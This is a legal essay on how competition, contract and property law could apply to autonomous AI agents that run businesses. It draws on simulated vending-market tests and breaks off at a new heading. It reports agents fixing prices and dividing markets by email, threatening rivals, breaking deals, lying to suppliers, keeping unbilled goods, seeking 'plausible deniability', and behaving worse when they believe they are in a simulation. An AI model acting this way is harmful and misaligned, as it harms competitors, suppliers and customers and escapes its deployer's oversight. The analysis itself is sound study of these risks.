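# Can competition and commercial law reach anticompetitive conduct by autonomous AI business agents?

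## AI agents that run businesses and the law that might apply to them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, such as sending emails, buying goods or setting prices, without a person approving each one. Companies have begun to let agents run small businesses, mostly as experiments. Competition, contract and property law already govern how a business treats its rivals, suppliers and customers. Courts developed those rules for human decisions, and it is unsettled how well they fit decisions made by software.

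In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) describing its model Claude Mythos Preview and the model's safety tests. One sentence reports what an AI agent running on the model did in a simulated market. The agent turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer and then threatened to cut off its supplies "to dictate its pricing". It also knowingly kept a duplicate shipment for which the supplier had not billed it. No real rival or supplier lost anything. If the same things had happened between real vending companies in San Francisco, whom could the rival and the supplier sue, could anyone be prosecuted, and on what grounds?

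AI agents already run real businesses, though small ones. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an early trial with Andon Labs, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs tests AI models by having them run businesses. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), it had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related firms by that month. AI agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and total sales came to a little over $14,000.

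Andon Labs has since moved on to whole shops and cafés. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that AI agents there hire staff and manage supply chains without a single human decision-maker. Petersson was describing his own company, and the results of another Andon Labs project, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, are less impressive. In that project, AI models think up businesses and run them in the real world. The fifteen businesses listed there in early December 2026 had made twelve sales in total, and all fifteen were losing money.

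### How Vending-Bench 2 and Arena work

The simulation in Anthropic's report is based on an earlier test. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) examined whether a model could keep a very simple business going over a very long run. Many could for a while, but every model failed in some runs. Models misread delivery schedules, forgot their orders or fell into loops from which they rarely recovered. The paper also gave a safety reason for measuring the ability to earn money, which is that in many scenarios of dangerous AI the system first has to acquire capital.

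Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version of the simulation. The AI agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and it pays $2 a day for the location. If it misses this fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early. The agent searches the internet for wholesalers, negotiates with them by email and orders goods, which arrive at a storage space. It then uses software tools to move them into the machine. How much simulated customers buy depends on price, weather, season and day of the week. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

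Andon Labs added difficulties it had met with its real machines. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, deliveries run late, and a trusted supplier can go out of business. Unhappy customers can demand refunds at any time, and each refund costs the agent money. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, so it does not include unrealised profits or measure honesty.

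All this information is in the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before work begins. The solo version of the prompt gives the agent a name, Charles Paxton, and an employer, a fictitious company, Vendings and Stuff, which will provide no further help. In September 2026, the best average balance on the leaderboard was about $15,500, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000. If that estimate is close, the agents could have earned much more by buying and pricing better, without mistreating anyone.

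Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents at the same location. Each runs its own machine for its own score, but the agents can email one another, trade and cooperate. Petersson and his co-founder Axel Backlund said in *Reality*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast, that the agents also share the same suppliers and can see what is in one another's inventories. Customers almost always pick the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), so a price cut by one machine quickly takes sales from the others. The agents also have a tool for reporting another agent's unfair behaviour. Economists would recognise much of this setup as favourable to collusion, since there are few sellers, the goods are nearly identical and each agent has a good view of what its rivals are doing.

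In the Mythos Preview test, the prompt also identified the other agents as competitors that the agent could reach by email, and set it the goal of outperforming them and maximising its profits relative to theirs. It included a warning that after a year "only the most profitable agents will be allowed to continue operating" and the rest would be shut down. The competitors were two earlier Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

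Two features of that prompt matter for the law. First, it did not tell the agent to threaten anyone or to keep goods it had not paid for, so the agent chose those methods itself. Second, it set a relative goal, which makes a dollar that a rival loses worth as much as a dollar that the agent earns. An ordinary company wants profit and has no reason to spend money to hurt a competitor unless it expects to profit later. Some real deployers will probably write prompts like this one, but such a prompt makes hostile conduct more attractive than a plain instruction to make money would.

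### What the simulation can and cannot show

Andon Labs judged Mythos Preview substantially more aggressive than the two models it competed against, neither of which did what the sentence describes. The sentence contains all the published detail. It omits the wording of the threat, the prices, the value of the shipment, the number of runs, whether the rival gave in and whether the supplier ever noticed, all of which a court would want to know. In the Latent Space interview, Petersson declined to comment on Mythos Preview beyond what was in the system card.

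The model tested was an earlier version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that it regretted being unable to give Andon Labs the final version. Its other internal tests suggested that the final version would behave somewhat better, though those tests generally did not combine several agents with long runs. Anthropic offered the final version only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work, so no vending company could have used it.

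Similar behaviour has reappeared in later tests, which gives legal analysis a firmer basis than a single incident would. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a later Anthropic model that planned to make a competitor a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for. The same post shows how quickly conduct can change between versions. Claude Opus 5 suggested or entered a price cartel in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. These samples are small (the three newest models met in only four Arena games), and Andon Labs has warned against reading too much into one evaluation. Still, a business that updates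 the model under its AI agent may find that the agent treats competitors quite differently.

The harder problem is that models often work out that they are in a simulation. Andon Labs quotes Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". The same model might behave better towards real people, but Backlund did not think it obvious that a model would notice when its customers were real, because developers train models in many simulations and often tell them that the setting is real.

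Andon Labs has also varied the prompt, though its founders would discuss the results only for models other than Mythos Preview. The agents behaved worse when the prompt said that they were in a simulation and that their actions affected nobody. The misconduct stopped when the prompt said that only ethical behaviour counted towards the score. Between those extremes, the agents became less aggressive as the instructions did. This may be the most useful finding for lawyers, because a business chooses the instructions, writes them down and may later have to hand them over in court.

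So the simulation is decent evidence that current models can arrive at such methods on their own when they have a commercial goal and nobody is watching. We can infer little from it about how often this would happen in real trade, where suppliers chase unpaid invoices, rivals complain to regulators and accounts staff eventually check the stock. It also cannot show harm to competition, which some of the rules below require.

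### The legal rules in outline

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. It covers only joint conduct, so a company that raises its price independently does not violate it. Agreements can be horizontal, between competitors at the same level of trade, or vertical, between a supplier and its customer. Horizontal price fixing falls under the per se rule, which makes it illegal without proof of harm. Courts judge most other agreements, including vertical ones, under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's actual harm to competition against its benefits. An AI agent that supplies a competitor has both a horizontal and a vertical relationship with it, so the outcome of a case may depend on which relationship the court treats as primary.

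Section 2 forbids a single company from monopolising a market or attempting to. The plaintiff must show that the company has monopoly power or, for an attempt, a dangerous probability of gaining it. The plaintiff must also show conduct that shuts out rivals by means other than better products or lower prices, so being large is not an offence in itself. Any case built on the supply threat has an obvious weakness, because one vending machine on one street is unlikely to be a monopoly.

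Violations of the Sherman Act are felonies, although the Department of Justice mostly reserves criminal prosecution for plain cartels. The maximum penalties are a $100 million fine for a company, and a $1 million fine and ten years in prison for an individual. Courts can impose larger fines if the gain or loss from the violation was large enough. Private plaintiffs can sue for three times the loss a violation causes to their business or property.

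The European Union's founding treaties contain a corresponding pair of rules. Article 101 forbids agreements and "concerted practices" between undertakings that have the object or effect of restricting competition, and Article 102 forbids a dominant undertaking from abusing its position. An undertaking is any entity that carries on an economic activity, whatever its legal form. Unlike section 2, Article 102 covers exploitation, such as unfair prices, as well as the exclusion of rivals, and it has no separate offence of attempt. Fines can reach ten per cent of worldwide turnover. The UK's Competition Act 1998 contains very similar rules, known as the Chapter I and Chapter II prohibitions.

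Contract law covers the promises that an AI agent makes to suppliers and customers. A contract needs an offer, an acceptance and, in US and English law, consideration, which means that each side gives something in exchange. A party that breaks its promise normally owes the other side enough money to leave it as well off as if the promise had been kept, with nothing added as punishment. A supplier that agreed to a low price because of a false statement may be able to cancel the contract or claim damages.

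Conversion is the civil wrong of controlling someone else's goods in a way that seriously conflicts with the owner's rights. The wrongdoer usually has to pay the full value of the goods, as if forced to buy them. A company commits conversion if it sells cans that belong to someone else. If a supplier delivers cans by mistake and the company keeps them, whether that is conversion depends on who owned the cans after delivery.

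Restitution is the duty to return a benefit that one has no right to keep, whether or not one did wrong. For example, a person who receives a bank transfer meant for somebody else must return the money. Restitution is well suited to errors in billing and delivery because the supplier does not have to prove that anyone behaved badly.

### Who could be a defendant

An AI agent cannot be sued or prosecuted because it is not a legal person. The Sherman Act applies to a "person", a term it extends to corporations and associations but not to software. An AI agent also owns nothing with which to pay damages. If the business in Vending-Bench were real, its bank balance would belong to the company that owned it. Legislatures could make AI agents legal persons, as they did with corporations, but they have shown little interest. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the EU consider a legal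 status for the most sophisticated robots, but the European Commission did not take up the idea.

In law, an agent is a person who acts for another with that other's authority, as a sales representative does for an employer. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense because it is not a person, but someone may still be legally responsible for what it does.

The most likely defendant is the deployer, the business that uses the AI agent and takes the profit. The deployer chose the agent's goal, can read its emails, and has the money and the goods. In the simulation, the deployer is Vendings and Stuff.

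A manager who set up or supervised the agent could be sued or charged as an individual. In the United States, executives go to prison for price fixing, and UK law has a separate criminal offence for individuals who take part in cartels. The EU's own competition rules provide for fines on undertakings and leave the liability of individuals to national law. In every system, the case against a manager would be far easier to make if they had approved the agent's emails than if they had never opened them.

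The developer is the company that trained the underlying model, which in the Mythos Preview test was Anthropic. It normally earns a fee for use of the model regardless of the deployer's profit, and it often doesn't know that the rival or the supplier exists. An antitrust plaintiff would have to connect the developer to the unlawful agreement or the exclusionary conduct. A plaintiff could also try product liability or negligence, but both mostly compensate for injury and physical damage, and a competitor's lost profits are usually neither.

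A software vendor may come between the developer and the deployer, building a purchasing or pricing agent on someone else's model and selling it ready to use. Andon Labs has a similar role in the simulation because it wrote the prompt and the tools through which the model acts. A vendor that supplies several competitors is more legally exposed than one with a single customer, since its product can become the link between those competitors. One company can hold several of these roles, as Anthropic did in Project Vend, where it had trained the model and provided the premises.

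### Three questions in every case

Any claim about an AI agent's conduct raises three separate questions: whether a legal rule forbids the act, whose act it is, and whether the rule requires intent. People discussing AI and the law tend to conflate these questions, usually by asking who is responsible before showing that a rule forbids the act.

If two AI agents agree by email to charge the same price for a can of cola, the law forbids that kind of agreement, and the dispute will be about whether it counts as an agreement between the companies that deployed them. If the agents merely watch each other's prices and stop undercutting, US law may not forbid it. In that case, attributing the conduct to the companies would not make them liable, because a human manager could lawfully have done the same.

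Attribution is the legal step that treats an act or a state of mind as that of a particular person or company. The law has always needed it for companies, which cannot act or think by themselves, and courts have long experience attributing employees' acts to them. When an AI agent is involved, however, there may be no employee who carried out the act.

The intent required varies from rule to rule. Restitution requires none. Conversion requires an intention to control the goods, but an honest belief that they were one's own is no defence. In a civil price-fixing case, the plaintiff must prove an agreement but not that anyone meant to harm customers. A criminal conviction under the Sherman Act does require intent, as the Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978). Attempted monopolisation requires a specific intent to monopolise, even in a civil case. Under EU law,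 a company can infringe Article 101 without meaning to, but the European Commission can fine it only if it acted intentionally or negligently.

Whether the agent acted "knowingly", as Anthropic says, therefore matters a good deal for a theft charge but hardly at all for a restitution claim. The system card does not give the evidence for that word. In Andon Labs' other reports, such evidence is often the model's written reasoning, which can record, step by step, that the agent noticed an error and decided not to mention it. Prosecutors seldom get such explicit evidence from a human suspect. But the text comes from software, and before convicting a company on the basis of it, a court would have to accept both that it shows knowledge and that the knowledge was the company's.

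## AI agents that agree prices by email

Executives who fix prices usually meet in person and write little down, so much of a price-fixing case goes into proving that they agreed. The agents in Vending-Bench Arena negotiate by email, and in 2026 several of them proposed common prices, accepted them and threatened rivals that charged less. Their messages would be unusually direct evidence of an agreement in court.

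### The cartels of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 competed in an Arena against the older Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The website Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 got all three rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. The business magazine Inc. quotes part of an email in which Opus 4.6 told a rival that it was coordinating with "Owen Johnson", the name GPT-5.2 traded under. According to Futurism, the price of bottled water rose to $3, and Opus 4.6 wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!"

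Accounts differ on how many companies took part in this cartel. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Opus 4.6 fixed the price of bottled water with a single rival. The number hardly matters for liability, since two companies are enough for a conspiracy, but it would affect how many customers could claim.

In late May, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less often than earlier models. Some of these cartels fixed prices and others allocated markets, meaning that competitors divided the trade between them. In one run, Opus 4.8 considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, but decided that the simulation allowed price coordination by message. It then sent a reply agreeing to the proposal, raised the prices of its core drinks by about 34 per cent, and later noted that "the collusion held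 perfectly".

Opus 4.8 also policed its agreements and often threatened a price war against agents that charged less than the fixed price. In one email it told a rival to restore its "benchmark prices", warning that Opus 4.8 and a third agent had far deeper reserves and that the rival would run out of money first. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that a cartel survives only if its members can detect and punish cheating, and Arena agents can do both fairly easily.

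In June, Andon Labs reported on five Arena runs between Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 started every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, but GPT-5.5 never did. Despite colluding, Fable 5 finished behind both of the other models.

Because five runs is a small sample, Andon Labs also compared the two Claude models in its other internal business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of twelve runs and Opus 4.8 in four of twelve. If the two models were equally prone to collude, chance would produce a gap that wide roughly one time in ten, so the comparison suggests a difference but is not strong evidence of one. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. After adjusting for email volume, it still wrote about coordination at more than twice the rate of Opus 4.8.

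The best-known episode comes from an Arena round on 24 July between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the agents knew that their rivals were also AI agents, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised that everyone would sell out at a profit within a couple of days. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a blog post by Reece (2026) about TechCrunch's report.

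The agreement was fragile because, where customers almost always choose the cheapest machine, a one-cent price cut can nearly triple a seller's profit for a while. Suppose customers want 300 bottles and the three machines share the sales equally at $2.15. Each machine sells 100 bottles at a margin of 65 cents and earns $65. If one machine charges $2.14 and takes every customer, it earns 64 cents on each of 300 bottles, or $192, and the others earn nothing. In practice, that machine may run out of stock, and the others will cut their prices once they notice.

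Claude Opus 5 proposed dividing the market. It also broke cooperative agreements with rival agents, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

In the Arena, Sol made about $7,400, Opus 5 about $7,000 and Kimi K3 about $3,200. News reports often give Opus 5's result in this contest as $11,182, but that is its average on Andon Labs' single-player leaderboard, where it had no competitors to collude with. TechRepublic attributes the figure to a year of competitive operation, and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports it as the highest balance among the three models.

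The mistake matters because it suggests that collusion produced a record profit. Both Sol and Opus 5 earned less in the Arena than they did alone, even with the cartels. Their balances do not show how much of the money came from price-fixing, which a court would need to know to award damages.

Later models have colluded less. In the four Arena games that Andon Labs reported in September, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 formed no cartels. GPT-6 Sol won three of the games and averaged $10,530, well above the best balance in July. This suggests that a deployer can forbid its agents from agreeing prices by email without giving up much profit. It does not prove that independent pricing is more profitable, because the models were different from those in July and GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers.

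Models from companies other than Anthropic have also tried to agree prices, in settings other than vending machines. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects messages between models in simulated auctions. In different messages, DeepSeek R1 proposed that the other sellers agree to minimum asking prices of $66, $70 and $110. OpenAI's o4-mini suggested that every seller set an asking price of $102 in one round, and drafted a rotation plan, presumably so that sellers could take turns winning.

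### What the agents wrote about the law

Early in one run, Fable 5 ruled out price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, when a series of one-cent price cuts was hurting both it and a rival, it considered proposing an agreement, reasoning that this could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". On two other occasions, it described a plan as technically collusion and then went ahead with it.

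Andon Labs thinks models misbehave when training has rewarded it, but look for excuses to avoid thinking of themselves as bad. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to induce it. The company speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect the conduct, not on how much harm it would do. If that is right, antitrust enforcement would be harder, because it depends heavily on detection and the model would be less restrained when its conduct is hard to detect.

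One excuse was that the market was a simulation. Opus 4.8 treated collusion mostly as a question about the rules of a game. It joined one cartel because it thought the simulation permitted it and declined another because collusion was "probably against the rules". Claude Fable 5.2 went further in a single-player test in November. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that the model remembered reading the paper describing the benchmark, including how the simulation calculates demand for each product. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and that customers' complaints were test questions.

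This awareness could also skew the results the other way, because a model may collude less in what it takes to be an ethics test than in real trade.

An agent's mistaken belief that its market was simulated would probably be a poor defence. A human manager who sent cartel emails during what seemed to be a training exercise could argue that they never meant to agree anything with a real competitor. The deployer of an AI agent would struggle to make that argument, because it knowingly placed the agent in a real market.

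A plaintiff also does not need Fable 5's remark about illegality, because ignorance of the law does not excuse price fixing. Even in criminal cases, lower courts since *Gypsum* have generally asked only whether the defendant intended to join the agreement, not whether it intended the harm. The written reasoning would be more useful for showing what ambiguous emails meant. If an agent proposes "stabilising the market" and its reasoning from the same hour describes a price-fixing agreement, the deployer would struggle to argue that the email meant something else.

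### When an exchange of emails is an agreement

An agreement can violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act even if the parties exchanged no consideration, signed nothing and knew that no court would enforce it. In *American Tobacco v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court referred to a unity of purpose or a meeting of minds. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), it asked for evidence of a "conscious commitment to a common scheme" with an unlawful objective. Both phrases mean that each company has let the other know that it will take part in the scheme.

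Plaintiffs usually lack direct evidence of an agreement to fix prices. They can show that rivals' prices rose together, but rivals in a small market often follow one another's prices without any agreement. So plaintiffs have to add further evidence, known as plus factors, until an agreement becomes the more likely explanation. One example is a price rise that would have made no sense for a company acting alone. Emails in which agents agree prices are direct evidence, so plaintiffs who have them don't need plus factors. The emails here clearly contain both an offer and an acceptance. Sol named a price and gave its rivals a reason to accept it, and they accepted. Opus 4.8 received a proposal, agreed to it in writing and raised its prices.

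The February emails are only a slightly harder case. An email telling one rival that another is already coordinating is an invitation to join an existing plan. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all of them as recipients and demanded minimum ticket prices. The Supreme Court held that distributors who knew of the plan and followed it had conspired, even if they had never agreed directly with one another. If the Arena rivals responded to Opus 4.6's email by changing their water price to $3.00, a court could find an agreement without a written acceptance.

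Sol's proposed price floor is still price fixing, even though each seller remained free to charge more. In the *High Fructose Corn Syrup* litigation (2002), a federal appeals court said that agreeing on list prices is illegal per se even if every actual sale takes place below them. The US Justice Department has gone further, arguing in a brief quoted in Wilson Sonsini's *Global Cartel Law Quarterly Q3 2025* (2025) that competitors violate the per se rule if they agree to use pricing algorithms to generate starting-point prices, whatever they finally charge. The trial court dismissed that case, which concerned Las Vegas hotels, because the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged an agreement among the hotels, but in the Arena the emails would supply the agreement.

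The per se rule decides most of the remaining issues, and its classic statement is in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940). During the Depression, independent refiners in the Midwest were selling surplus petrol at very low prices. The major oil companies agreed that each would buy from particular refiners to keep this fuel from depressing the market. They argued that they were merely correcting ruinous competition. The Court held that this was no excuse, and that any combination to raise, lower, fix, peg or stabilise prices is illegal per se. Fable 5's "market stabilization" would therefore have been a poor defence, because the Court specifically prohibited agreements to stabilise prices.

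Under *Socony-Vacuum*, it also does not matter that one vending machine is a tiny business. The Court said in a footnote that the government need not show that the conspirators had the power to control the market or that they succeeded. No one has to define the market in a price-fixing case under section 1, although the three machines' share of it would be critical under section 2.

A deployer might argue that courts should not apply a rule as severe as the per se rule to a new technology before they understand it. *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979) gives this some support. The Supreme Court declined to apply the rule there to a blanket licence for thousands of songs, because the arrangement created something that no composer could sell alone. The Arena cartels created no such product, since the agents sold the same drinks from the same machines at higher prices. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County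 Medical Society* (1982), the Court also refused to justify the per se rule afresh for each industry that had seen little antitrust litigation. The software that wrote the emails is new, but it bears on whose agreement it is, not on what kind of agreement it is.

The Sherman Act applies only where the conduct affects commerce between states or with foreign countries. Courts interpret this requirement broadly, and fixing prices on machines stocked with national brands would probably meet it. If not, California's antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act, also forbids price fixing and allows treble damages.

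The agreements to divide a market would also be unlawful. *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990) concerned two bar-exam course providers that had agreed to stop competing in Georgia. The Supreme Court held that such agreements are unlawful on their face, whether or not the parties had previously competed in the same territory. If two agents agreed that one would sell the drinks and the other the snacks, customers would lose the choice between sellers just as surely as under a price floor.

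### Agents that cheat on the deal

Sol promised to charge $2.15 but almost immediately sold at $2.14. The oil companies' offence in *Socony-Vacuum* was the agreement itself, and section 1 of the Sherman Act requires no act to carry it out. So if Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 agreed on $2.15, their deployers had already violated section 1 before Sol broke its promise.

Sol's deployer could also argue that Sol never meant to keep to $2.15, so it made no commitment and there was no meeting of minds. I expect this argument to fail. A person who only pretends to join a conspiracy, such as an undercover police officer, does not count as a conspirator, but an undercover officer wants the conspiracy to fail. Sol's plan depended on its rivals holding their price at $2.15, so it shared the aim of keeping their prices up. And if Opus 5 and Kimi K3 each accepted a floor that was to bind all three, they had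 an agreement with each other whatever Sol intended. The argument would be stronger in a case with only two agents, because there would be no separate agreement between rivals.

European courts have dealt many times with companies that collude and then follow their own policy, and such companies are still liable. In *Cascades v Commission* (1998), a case about a cartonboard cartel, the EU's lower court observed that a company doing this may simply be exploiting the cartel for its own benefit.

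Cheating does affect damages. Customers can recover three times the overcharge, which is the difference between what they paid and what they would have paid under competition. If competition would have brought the price of a bottle down to $1.80, a customer who paid $2.14 lost 34 cents and could recover $1.02. Damages on ten thousand such sales would total $10,200, so probably only a class of customers or a state attorney general would sue. If the cartel collapses into a price war, the overcharge may disappear, leaving no private claim for damages.

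Each member of a cartel is liable for the overcharges on every member's sales. The Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that federal law does not allow a member that pays more than its share to recover the excess from the others. Kimi K3's deployer could therefore have kept to the agreement, lost most of its customers to Sol, and still been liable for the overcharges on Sol's sales as well as its own. It also could not have sued Sol's deployer for breaking the agreement, because courts do not enforce price-fixing contracts.

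### Invitations that a rival turns down

Fable 5 reasoned that the worst outcome of proposing a price-fixing deal was that its rival would ignore the proposal. This is wrong because even an unaccepted proposal has legal consequences, though they are milder than those of a cartel.

Section 1 does not cover attempts. GPT-5.5 turned Fable 5 down, so they had no agreement, and section 1 would not reach either deployer. The Justice Department's usual alternative comes from a telephone call in February 1982. Robert Crandall, the president of American Airlines, told Howard Putnam, who ran its rival Braniff, to raise fares by 20 per cent and promised to follow the next morning. Putnam had taped the call and gave the recording to the government.

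In *United States v. American Airlines* (1984), a federal appeals court held that the proposal could amount to attempted monopolisation under section 2. The two airlines together carried about three quarters of the passengers boarding at Dallas–Fort Worth airport, so they would have gained the power to control prices there as soon as Putnam said yes. The court thought this brought the proposal close enough to success to count as an attempt. The parties later settled.

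The theory fits vending machines only in unusual places, such as a sealed office building with three machines and no café, where an agreement between the machines' owners could create a monopoly over cold drinks. But Vending Times places the simulated machines on a busy San Francisco street, where real customers could walk to a corner shop. The government would also have to prove a specific intent to monopolise, so an agent's written reasoning might matter a great deal. Prosecutors have occasionally charged attempted collusion as wire fraud instead, and an appeals court upheld such a conviction in *United States v. Ames Sintering* (1990), but wire fraud requires a scheme to defraud somebody.

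Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act is a better fit because it forbids "unfair methods of competition". The Commission interprets this to include inviting a competitor to collude, even if the invitation fails and the company has no market power. In 2015 the Commission brought a case against Step N Grip, a small online seller of devices that stop rugs from curling. The company had emailed a competitor to suggest that both sell at $12.95 or $11.95, and the competitor reported the email. Fable 5 did almost the same thing with a different product.

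The sanction is light. Step N Grip agreed to an order not to repeat the conduct. The Commission cannot fine a company for a first violation of this kind, and private parties cannot sue under the Act. Companies have tended to settle these cases, so courts have rarely tested the Commission's interpretation. For a deployer, the investigation may be a greater risk than the sanction, because it could uncover other invitations that rivals did accept.

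### Concerted practices in the EU and the UK

EU law can reach some exchanges that fall short of an agreement. In the *Dyestuffs* case (1972), the Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as coordination in which companies, without reaching an actual agreement, knowingly cooperate in practice instead of facing the risks of competition. Each company must decide independently how to behave on the market. It may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do, but it may not have contact with them that removes uncertainty about what they will do next.

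The rules of proof also favour the authorities. In *Commission v Anic* (1999), the Court held that competitors who have concerted with one another and remain active in the market are presumed to have taken account of what they learned. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), it held that a single meeting can be enough. A company can defend itself by showing that it openly distanced itself from the plan or reported it to the authorities.

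Suppose a competitor emails an AI agent in Berlin to say that it will charge €2.15 from Monday and hopes others will do the same. The agent does not reply, and on Monday it charges €2.15. In the United States, a plaintiff would have to persuade a court that the silence and the price together amounted to acceptance. An EU authority would have an easier case, since a company that accepts such information without objecting and stays in the market will have trouble showing that it ignored the information. An agent that only deletes such emails may therefore leave its deployer open to liability, and the deployer would do better to have the agent refuse clearly and alert a person.

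NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that Fable 5 once told a rival in writing that it would not enter into any agreement to fix prices, while reasoning privately that matching the cartel's higher prices would probably maximise everyone's profit. If it then matched those prices, US law would probably treat that as independent conduct. In the EU, such a clear refusal should count as distancing itself from the cartel, and the private plan would not change that if the agent could see its rivals' prices anyway. The European Commission would take more interest if the rival's email had told Fable 5 about future price increases.

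Small businesses have limited protection from competition law in Europe. Article 101 applies only to agreements that may affect trade between member states. An agreement covering three machines on one street would rarely meet that test, but national competition laws contain similar prohibitions. In the UK, companies with a small combined turnover are generally immune from fines for infringing the Chapter I prohibition, but the immunity does not cover price-fixing agreements.

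### Two agents in one company, and two companies with one model

This analysis applies only when the agents work for different companies. If a company owns two vending machines and has a separate AI agent run each one, the agents may agree on any price by email. In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire under section 1, because they have a single economic interest. That reasoning is even stronger within one company, whose employees normally cannot conspire with each other under section 1 either. EU law reaches a similar result by treating companies under common control as one undertaking.

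The same two emails agreeing on a price can be a felony if the machines have different owners, or ordinary management if they have the same owner. An agent that sees only pseudonyms may be unable to tell which case applies. A deployer with several agents could help by telling them which machines it owns and blocking messages about price to all the others.

If two competing companies use agents that run on the same model, such as Claude, a defendant might argue that Claude wrote both sides of the conversation and that nobody can conspire with themselves. The Supreme Court's decision in *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010) suggests that this argument would fail. The league's teams licensed their logos through a jointly owned company and claimed to be a single entity in doing so. The Court looked past the legal form and asked whether the arrangement joined separate economic actors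 pursuing separate economic interests. It found that the teams were capable of conspiring because they competed with one another and kept their own profits.

Two vending companies that use the same model are separate in the same way. Each owns its stock, keeps its takings and sets its own instructions, and the two copies of the model ordinarily share no memory or bank account. The companies are like two firms whose negotiators trained at the same school, although copies of a model are much more alike than two graduates. That similarity may make agreement easier to reach, but a court would still see two decision-makers. Collusion also doesn't require the same model, since the February cartel included models from three developers.

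Competitors do not form an agreement merely by choosing the same model. Each may have bought Claude independently because it is good at the job. The conspiracy lies in the agents' agreement on prices by email, and without those emails a plaintiff would have to show an agreement some other way.

If a court treats the emails as the companies' own, I think it would easily find an agreement in the July case, and in the February and May cases if the accounts are accurate. A defendant could object that *Monsanto* refers to a "conscious commitment" and that software isn't conscious. But companies aren't conscious either, and courts have always found their commitments in what others wrote and did on their behalf. These emails are clearer than most such evidence. The objection has force only against the assumption that an AI agent's emails count as the deploying company's own.

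## Who answers when an AI agent fixes prices

Emails in which AI agents agree on prices prove a cartel between companies only if the emails count as the companies' own. Daniel Glad, who runs criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, explained the department's approach to this problem in *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech he gave in San Francisco on 14 May 2026. He asked what changes when a conspirator sends an autonomous AI agent to coordinate with other conspirators or their agents.

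Glad argued that little changes. Prosecutors have always proved intent from what conspirators said, wrote and did. In Glad's view, intent "travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system". A court should therefore ask what people knew and what they did with that knowledge, regardless of who typed the code. The head of a business is guilty if they knowingly use software to do what they could not lawfully do themselves.

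This fits the best-known precedent, in which David Topkins pleaded guilty in 2015 to using pricing algorithms to coordinate the prices of posters sold on Amazon, according to PYMNTS's *Between Efficiency and Illegality*. Topkins and the other sellers had agreed to fix prices and used software to carry out the agreement, so his intent was clear. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *DOJ Antitrust official lays out criminal enforcement playbook for algorithmic pricing cases* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has not yet brought a criminal case over an algorithmic pricing tool. That seems inconsistent with Topkins's plea, unless it means only tools that several competitors share.

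Glad's examples also start with someone who has already decided to collude. Suppose instead that Vendings and Stuff, the fictitious company in the simulation, were real. Its manager tells an AI agent to maximise profit, gives it an email account and never looks at the messages. The agent agrees with two rivals that none of them will sell a drink for less than $2.15. The manager could truthfully deny knowing about the cartel if prosecutors asked.

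Glad did not claim to settle such cases, and told the audience that the speech neither previewed a charging theory nor made law. But Glad also warned companies against blaming the software, saying that "The model did it" is not compliance but "the beginning of the next question". For Vendings and Stuff, the next question is whether a cartel can be attributed to the company when nobody there knew about it.

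### When an employee disobeys

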